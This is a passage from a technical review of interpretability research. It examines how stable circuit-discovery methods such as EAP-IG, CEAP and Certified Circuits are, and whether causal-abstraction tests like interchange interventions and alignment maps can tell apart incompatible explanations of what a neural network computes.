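Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG on three tasks: indirect object identification, Greater-Than, and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb). They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from an original dataset, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and, for the first two tasks, paraphrased the prompts.

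The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561, and about 89% at 0.8. The paraphrase average leaves out one task, so a fairer comparison uses only the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests. Their means were 0.43 under the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

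The table shows these five combinations. The number in brackets is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
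| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |

Méloux and colleagues take the gap between the columns to mean that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to a change in the prompts' wording. But drawing with replacement should make averages vary about as much as drawing new datasets of the same size, so the large gap between those two columns suggests that the runs also differed in some other way, such as dataset size. The errors also suggest a difference between the runs. On indirect object identification, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts under the bootstrap, but on only 15% to 22% with new datasets. Circuit quality can't be the whole explanation,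 because on Greater-Than the errors were similar and the overlaps still differed.

High overlap can also be uninformative. GPT-2 small had a perfect overlap index of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but the circuit found with the default settings had only one edge.

### Different settings

Changing the search settings on the same data can produce circuits that share few edges. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found Greater-Than circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three, a Jaccard overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so there was little reason to prefer either one based on error rate.

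On indirect object identification, the two circuits had nine and six edges and shared only one, so the overlap fell to 0.071. This is weaker evidence that the task has several good circuits, because each of these two circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

The index can also be low because the circuits differ in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, one setting gave a circuit of 7 edges and another gave one of 448. Their index was 0.016, which is the value we get if the larger circuit contains all 7 edges of the smaller one.

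Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once when searching for Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common in 49%. All the circuits therefore excluded the same 98% or more of the edges, and they differed in which of the remaining 464 they included.

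Some of this variation comes from changing the corrupted input, which changes the effect that the scores estimate, and is not error. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the word vectors, and the selected edges changed with the strength of the noise. Even a perfect search could return different circuits for weak and strong noise.

### Instability and non-identifiability

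Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Instability does not prove non-identifiability, because it could also come from sampling noise or a poor approximation.

Stability does not prove identifiability either. Suppose two edges have the same effect and the circuit has room for only one. A program that always keeps the edge listed first will return the same circuit every time, although the other edge would do equally well. To test identifiability, researchers have to look for other circuits that fit the evidence, because repeating a search only measures how reproducible it is.

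Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, but they stress that this threshold is tentative. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task passed, the one with the single-edge circuit. A fixed threshold also doesn't distinguish losing a minor edge from losing the most important one.

### Better edge scores

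One response is to improve the scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, even if the edge's value hardly changes during that step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change that actually occurs:

$$S_{\mathrm{cond}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big[M_e(x^{k+1}) - M_e(x^k)\big]^\top \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k).$$

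An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three equal stretches of the line, an edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge therefore contributes $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$ to the output, which is also its conductance score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, so it would rank this edge above one that contributes 1.

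Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in real networks, because their components interact.

CEAP was tested on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, with a separate circuit search for each set. Different sentence templates were kept separate. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more. They were not consistently better than EAP-IG circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour. CEAP seems to remove some noise from the circuit selection, though its circuits still vary from sample to sample.

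### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Another response is to run an existing search on many random subsets of the dataset and keep only the components it selects consistently. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search on 1,000 subsets, each made by deleting every example with probability $p$. They keep a component if they can show with high confidence that the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of such subsets. They certify it as outside the circuit if the search leaves it out equally consistently. Otherwise they abstain, which also leaves the component out.

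In the image experiments, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. Each image appears in only 40% of the subsets, so replacing one image can change a component's selection rate by at most 0.4. A component that starts above 95% stays above 55%, which is still a majority. In general, the majority decision survives $r$ insertions, deletions or replacements as long as

$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p}.$$

This gives one edit for the image experiments and 8 to 59 edits for the language experiments, which used 100 prompts per task. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all certified components, with 99.9% confidence.

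Anani and colleagues prove that these edits cannot flip the majority decision on any certified component. They also state that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof does not establish this. A component selected in 96% of subsets could fall to 56% after one edit, which is still a majority but below the 95% needed to stay in the circuit. A component just below the threshold could also rise above it and enter.

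The guarantee covers only reruns of the same procedure with the same settings on a slightly edited dataset. It does not cover a different scoring method, cutoff or corruption. It also does not establish that the components cause the behaviour, since a search that always made the same mistake would also satisfy it.

Large values of $r$ also require deleting most of the prompts. Tolerating 59 edits means deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, so a random subset drawn from 100 prompts contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets are empty. The certificate then mostly reflects what the search finds in single prompts.

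The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of certified circuits, which has to be measured. In GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. A circuit that is more accurate than the network also cannot be reproducing all of the network's mistakes.

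### Testing one chosen circuit

In 2024, before these stability studies, Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests that check whether an already chosen circuit has the properties claimed for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Méloux and colleagues note that such tests treat the circuit as fixed, so they don't show whether another search would find it. Test results are also more credible on new prompts, because a search can pick edges that happen to work well on the prompts it used.

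The way a test combines prompts matters as well. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit's output}}{\text{change in the full model's output}}\right|,$$

where the change is from the corrupted to the clean input. On one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but a larger circuit reached about 80. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values usually occur when the full model's output hardly changes, the same weakness that the normalised recovery score has.

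They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. This prevents a few prompts from dominating the result, but it also lets errors cancel. Suppose the full model's output changes by 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, while the circuit's changes by 0.9 and 0.11. The relative errors on the two prompts are 0.1 and 10, which average to 5.05, a very poor score. The relative error computed from the totals is 0, a perfect score. The average absolute gap, 0.1, describes the circuit's error better than either.

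Researchers must also choose which connections to leave intact during the test. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so information can flow through connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

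### New sentence templates

Wu and colleagues also searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts, which were written in many templates. The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while those in different groups had almost no edges in common. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.8 after paraphrasing.

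These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before selecting edges. Suppose prompts in template A rely on ten edges and prompts in template B rely on ten others. Every dataset with an even mix of the two could then yield the same 20-edge circuit, with an overlap of 1, even though circuits for single prompts from A and B would share no edges.

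Several other differences may contribute:

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit comes from | A dataset of prompts | A single prompt |
| Subject-verb agreement | Not paraphrased | The clearest separation between templates |
| Edge scores | EAP-IG | CEAP |
| Typical circuit size | Usually a few dozen edges or fewer | Hundreds of edges or more |

Noise from using single prompts cannot explain the two groups by itself, because circuits within a group were similar. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to find several circuits for each template, each from a different sample of prompts, using the same scores and circuit size throughout. They could then compare how much circuits from the same template overlap with how much circuits from different templates do.

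Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in endlessly many ways. In one example that supports this concern, they took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. The difference was 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit but -0.22 with the borrowed one, so the model preferred the wrong form. The transfer worked better in the opposite direction, lowering the difference only from 0.35 to 0.26. This single pair of prompts doesn't show how often circuits fail to transfer.

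### Different edges, same mechanism

Circuits that share few edges can still work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying word frequency while keeping the task fixed. A model receives a sequence such as A B C D, followed by unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The words in each sequence came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four.

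The searches used ACDC, which removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The table compares the average overlap between circuits from the same band with the average overlap between circuits from different bands. It also shows how accurate circuits found on rarer words were on more common words, and the reverse.

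| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy, rarer to commoner | Accuracy, commoner to rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Two circuits from the same word-frequency band in Pythia-1.4B had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher who looked only at the circuits' edges might conclude that the models use a separate mechanism for rare words.

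The functional tests suggest otherwise. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition recovered none by themselves. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. Only 1% to 2% of these condition-specific edges appeared in all three searches. Swapping internal activations between inputs from different bands also gave no sign of separate computations.

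A positive control makes this negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests that had given the negative result detected a difference in both edges and function.

Different edge lists therefore don't establish that the mechanisms differ. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since circuits for rare words kept more edges. The results of their smaller study of subject-verb agreement fit that explanation. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in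 four of the five models.

They also did not vary sentence templates, so we cannot tell from their results whether the two groups that Wu and colleagues found use different mechanisms. Finding out would require running the same transfer tests with circuits for each template.

### What a circuit report should include

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the search settings, the circuit's stability under resampling and the effect of changing the corruption. The other studies add requirements for testing a circuit and for applying it to new prompts.

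| Item to report | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| Templates, number of prompts and how they were generated | Which inputs the claim covers |
| Corrupted inputs, replacement values and output measure | Which effect the scores estimate |
| Scoring method, cutoff, pruning rule and full list of edges | Whether the same search gives the same circuit |
| How often each edge appears across resampled and new datasets, with circuit sizes | Which parts of the circuit are stable |
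| Results under other reasonable settings | Whether the circuit depends on one choice of method |
| Edge-level accuracy on new prompts, with an interval and a comparison with random circuits of the same size | Whether the selected edges reproduce the behaviour |
| The effect of ablating the circuit in the full model | Whether the behaviour depends on these edges |
| Accuracy on templates that played no part in the search | Whether the claim extends beyond the original wording |

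How often each edge appears is more informative than a single overlap figure, because it distinguishes edges that appear consistently from those near the cutoff. Researchers can also measure the effects of edges near the cutoff exactly, by patching each one. Patching the 50 closest edges on 1,000 inputs takes 50,000 runs, compared with about 32 million for every edge in GPT-2 small. This removes the approximation error for those edges but not the sampling error, and it misses any important edge that the approximate scores ranked far below the cutoff.

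## Can incompatible explanations pass the same causal tests?

A circuit is a list of connections, and even a perfectly stable list does not establish what those connections compute. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher must specify the algorithm's intermediate results and which activations hold them. The usual test is to change an intermediate result in both the network and the algorithm and see whether their outputs still agree. A network can pass this test for several different algorithms, including some it does not use.

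### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network receives three whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its hidden layer computes $p = a + b$ and $q = c$, and its output is $y = p + q$. A researcher proposes an algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ to get $S$ and then adds $c$. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and here it sets $S = p$.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

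$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we apply an intervention $i$ to the network $\mathcal{L}$, run the network, and translate the resulting state with $\tau$. On the right, we translate the intervention with $\omega$, apply the translated intervention to the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and run the algorithm.

An interchange intervention is activation patching carried out in both the network and the algorithm. Suppose the base input, whose run we edit, is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the source input is $(4, 5, 7)$. We replace the base value $p = 3$ in the network with the source value 9, and the output becomes $9 + 3 = 12$. Replacing $S = 3$ with 9 in the algorithm also gives 12.

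Now consider a rival algorithm that adds $b$ and $c$ to get $T$ and then adds $a$. No edit to this hidden layer can match the rival's predictions on every pair. The inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$ give the same hidden state, $(3, 3)$, so the same swap must give them the same output. But with $T = 12$ taken from the source, the rival predicts 13 for the first input and 14 for the second. Interchange interventions can therefore refute an algorithm.

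Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the IIA, the share of swaps after which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\text{network}}^{(n)} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{(n)}\,\big].$$

A wrong algorithm's predictions can match the network's outputs by chance. If we swap $p$ but compare the outputs with the wrong algorithm's predictions, the two match whenever $a - c$ is the same in both inputs. For digits drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of input pairs. When a task has only two possible answers, chance agreement can be around 50%.

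In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neuron. Suppose the hidden units instead hold $h_1 = p + q$ and $h_2 = p - q$, and the output is $h_1$. The base state $(h_1, h_2)$ is $(6, 0)$ and the source state is $(16, 2)$. Swapping in the source value of $h_1$ gives an output of 16, and swapping in that of $h_2$ leaves the output at 6. Swapping in the source's component along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 6 to both units and gives the predicted output of 12.

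Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, looks for such directions. It learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden layer that makes the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both states, copies a few coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[P R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - P)R\,h_{\text{base}}\big],$$

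where $P$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then measures the IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

### Three algorithms in one network

Suppose another network's hidden layer copies the inputs, $h = (a, b, c)$, and its output adds all three numbers in one step. The table shows swaps for three algorithms, using the same base and source inputs as before.

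| Algorithm | Units swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $a$ and $b$, then $c$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $(4, 5, 3)$ | 12 | 12 |
| Add $b$ and $c$, then $a$ | $h_2$ and $h_3$ | $(1, 5, 7)$ | 13 | 13 |
| Add $a$ and $c$, then $b$ | $h_1$ and $h_3$ | $(4, 2, 7)$ | 13 | 13 |

All three algorithms have an IIA of 100% on any set of inputs, so testing more pairs cannot distinguish them. Each correctly predicts how the output responds when its own intermediate sum changes. They conflict only if the researcher also claims that the network adds the numbers in the order a given algorithm specifies. This network adds them all at once.

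### Every explanation of a small XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often trained networks have several explanations. They used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

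Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates that each neuron could represent. An interpretation counted as consistent if applying the gate to a neuron's translated inputs always gave the same result as running the network and translating the neuron's activation into 0 or 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

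They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results with an IIA of 100%. After discarding mappings contained in larger ones, they had 159, with some for each algorithm.

Unlike the readings of circuits, the 159 mappings had to pass interchange interventions, so they are better evidence that causal tests do not settle which explanation is correct.

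Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, but differ in the algorithm or its location. Explanations that differ only in location can both be correct. For example, if a network computes $S$ in one layer and copies it to the next, swapping $S$ in either layer has the same effect. Different algorithms are harder to reconcile, although several can correctly describe the effects of swaps, as in the copying network.

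Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with two hidden layers of 2 to 5 neurons each. This time they tested every suitable formula built from AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth. For XOR, a depth of 3 gave 56 algorithms. Among networks for which they found any explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

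The larger counts partly reflect combinatorics, so they do not measure how much the explanations disagree. If ten components can each be in or out of a circuit without affecting its behavior, they multiply the number of circuits by 1,024, but these do not amount to 1,024 different theories of the network. The search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network, so the true totals are higher.

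Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. The reduction was statistically significant up to four gates. Beyond that, the counts showed no reliable change. A likely reason for the reduction is that a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons.

These results are hard to extend to language models. A network with two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations, apart from added noise, so many gates fit the same neuron. A language model receives vastly more inputs, which could rule out more candidates, but it also has vastly more components in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any of these can be combined with the whole first part of the network, so the full network has at least as many.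 But those last layers had three neurons each, no more than the toy networks, so the result provides little evidence about wide layers. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is in large models.

### Alignment maps without restrictions

The alignments so far have used groups of neurons or rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five conditions, if any such function is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it.

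| Condition | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts do | Inputs that can be any real numbers |
| No lost information | Different inputs produce different states in every layer | A layer that keeps only $a + b$ and $c$ |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some state leads to each possible output | A last layer too small for its vocabulary |
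| Enough room | The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare one in every layer | A network too shallow or narrow for the algorithm |
| Correct behaviour | The network gives the right output for every input | An untrained network |

The proof builds the answers into the map. For example, with four inputs and a layer of two neurons, the map can translate the layer's state on input 1 into the code $(1, 1)$, its state on input 2 into $(2, 2)$, and so on. Either number alone then identifies the input, so we can look up the algorithm's intermediate value from the first number.

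Copying the first number from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives the code $(3, 1)$. No ordinary run has this code, so we can translate it back into any network state that is still unused. From the code we can work out which two inputs were combined, and therefore what the algorithm would output after the swap. We choose a state from which the network gives that output, and do the same for the other 11 mixed codes. The IIA is then 100%, whatever the network normally computes.

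The construction still works for an infinite list of inputs because there are more real numbers than items on any list, so some codes and states always remain unused. Sutter and colleagues repeat it layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve the information that later variables need. They also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information about the input. Both proofs assume exact real numbers and ignore the rounding that computers do.

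The first adding network's hidden layer represents $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$ identically, which loses the difference in $b + c$ between them. Even an unrestricted map therefore cannot make the network match the algorithm that adds $b$ and $c$ first.

An unrestricted map can mislead even without a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which a system sees two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, giving $B_1$ and $B_2$, and then compares the results. If 1 means "same" and -1 means "different", its output is the product $B_1 B_2$.

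Another circuit computes the final answer $D_2$ directly from all four objects. It also records the result for the first pair, $D_1$, but never uses it. We can still translate its state into the algorithm's variables by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = D_1 D_2$. If every object matches its partner, the state is $D = (1, 1)$, which translates to $B = (1, 1)$. Replacing $B_1$ with -1 gives $B = (-1, 1)$, which translates back to $D = (-1, -1)$. The circuit's output becomes -1, matching the algorithm's output. The outputs match for every swap, because translating back changes $D_2$ whenever $D_1$ changes.

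### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. For a version of the pairs task, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA of the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had already merged the two comparisons before that layer. With a flexible non-linear map, built from ten layers of an invertible neural network, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. So where the network apparently held the comparisons depended on the choice of map. On an untrained network, the most flexible map they tried still reached an IIA above 80%.

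They then studied indirect object identification in the Pythia language models. Their algorithm chooses which name to output using a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. For those two, IIA was lower after training.

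In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only at about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Linear maps got close to perfect IIA only at the end, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not meet its condition of correct behaviour. Their skill must have come from the map, which Sutter and colleagues trained on the algorithm's answers. Causal abstraction also requires the network to agree with the algorithm on ordinary runs, without any swaps, and an untrained model does not. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would expose these cases, but it would not expose a trained network that solves the task in some other way.

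### Restricting the map to linear functions

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS originally did. This excludes the map for the circuit with the unused $D_1$. When a swap changes $D_1$ from 1 to -1, that map has to lower $D_2$ if $D_2$ was 1 and raise it if $D_2$ was -1. A linear swap between two runs with equal $D_2$ adds the same amount in both cases, so it cannot lower $D_2$ in one and raise it in the other.

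There are also positive reasons to use linear maps. The next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. In 2025, they knew of no one who had shown that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly.

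Smaller networks provide such examples. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol as a vector. The vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. A linear test could reject a correct algorithm for a network like this. Sutter and colleagues add that researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how networks encode information, but if they restrict the test to linear maps, they already assume part of the answer.

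The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. All three algorithms passed in the copying network, where the alignments were plain groups of neurons.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make an algorithm pass a causal test by joining parts of the network that are unconnected in ordinary runs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two directions in the activations into one feature. The discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property, and the steering direction changes the output when someone moves the activations along it. Swapping the combined feature makes the property seem to control the output, even though the network itself never connects the two directions.

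In one thought experiment, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the neuron and this direction so that a swap from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". A researcher might then conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

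An ordinary run would expose this mistake, because the model continues the unedited sentence about the woman with "is". A similar mistake is harder to detect in a network that adds three inputs. One hidden unit holds $u = a + b$ and has no outgoing connections. Another computes $t = a + b + c$ directly from the inputs, and $t$ is the output. Suppose we test whether this network implements the algorithm that computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, using a linear map that reads $S$ from $u$ and $c$ from $t - u$.

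For the earlier inputs, the base state $(u, t)$ is $(3, 6)$ and the source state is $(9, 16)$. Swapping $S$ sets $u$ to 9 and keeps $t - u$ at 3, so the new state is $(9, 12)$ and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. The prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, and the algorithm also matches the network on every ordinary run. A check for unnatural states would find nothing, because the input $(4, 5, 3)$ also produces $(9, 12)$. By contrast, in the earlier dispute about subspace patching, the patch in the small network worked through a unit that was inactive on every input.

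Changing $u$ while holding $t$ fixed reveals the problem because the output stays the same. In the first adding network, where $p$ feeds the output, changing $p$ while holding $q$ fixed changes the output. This check is easy when one unit has no outgoing connections. In a real network, most directions affect later computation, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently.

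The map in this example is linear but not a rotation, and a rotation that swaps a single direction could not produce the same result. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were also slightly more flexible than rotations. With those maps, DAS found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps or rotations.

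### Trading accuracy against complexity

A researcher can try maps of increasing complexity and report the IIA for each, instead of choosing one kind in advance. An algorithm that reaches 95% with a linear map would then count as better supported than one that needs eight non-linear layers.

Nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. If one algorithm reaches 90% with a linear map and another 99% with a two-layer map, the definition of causal abstraction does not determine which to prefer. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can memorise the property it is meant to detect. Sutter and colleagues recall several remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or measuring the length of its description, but consider the debate unresolved.

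The curve can still be informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map scored almost the same before and after training, so its score can't be used to tell what the model learned. The linear map's score rose with training. However, a swap counts as correct only if the model outputs the right name, which an untrained model rarely does, whatever it encodes. The rise therefore reflects both the model's growing ability to do the task and any change in how it represents the order of the names.

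### New inputs and new interventions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if any allowed map makes the two agree. They do not think every such implementation explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs, after further training, or on new versions of a loosely defined task.

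Their example is a child who learns the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same steps should work for a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation was too broad. Similarly, an alignment found on some of a network's inputs should also work on others.

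Lookup maps tend to fail this requirement. When Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on different names, the IIA was low. The near-perfect scores came from test sentences whose names had appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can find it from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on the rest.

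Geiger and colleagues also say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That is true of only one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tested on the pairs task, the one whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. The maps were learnable for the other two algorithms and for indirect object identification.

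Some evidence suggests that alignments can help predict behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The model tended to answer correctly when it applied its existing algorithm to the new input.

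Requiring an explanation to generalise is a good way to rule out memorised maps, but more than one explanation can still pass. The three algorithms in the copying network work for all numbers, and so does the parasite in the network with the idle unit. Changing $u$ alone exposes the parasite, so new interventions are more useful against it than new inputs. New interventions don't distinguish the algorithms in the copying network, because any change to its hidden layer changes each algorithm's variables in a way that correctly predicts the new output.

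### Finding where an explanation holds

An IIA between chance and 100% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the outputs the algorithm predicts, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

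Li and colleagues first applied this to GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, which is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true or if $o_3$ is true. Each $o$ stands for a comparison between symbols in the prompt and is true half the time. The trained model answered 99.7% of test prompts correctly. They deliberately began with a crude algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found an alignment for this algorithm at one position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

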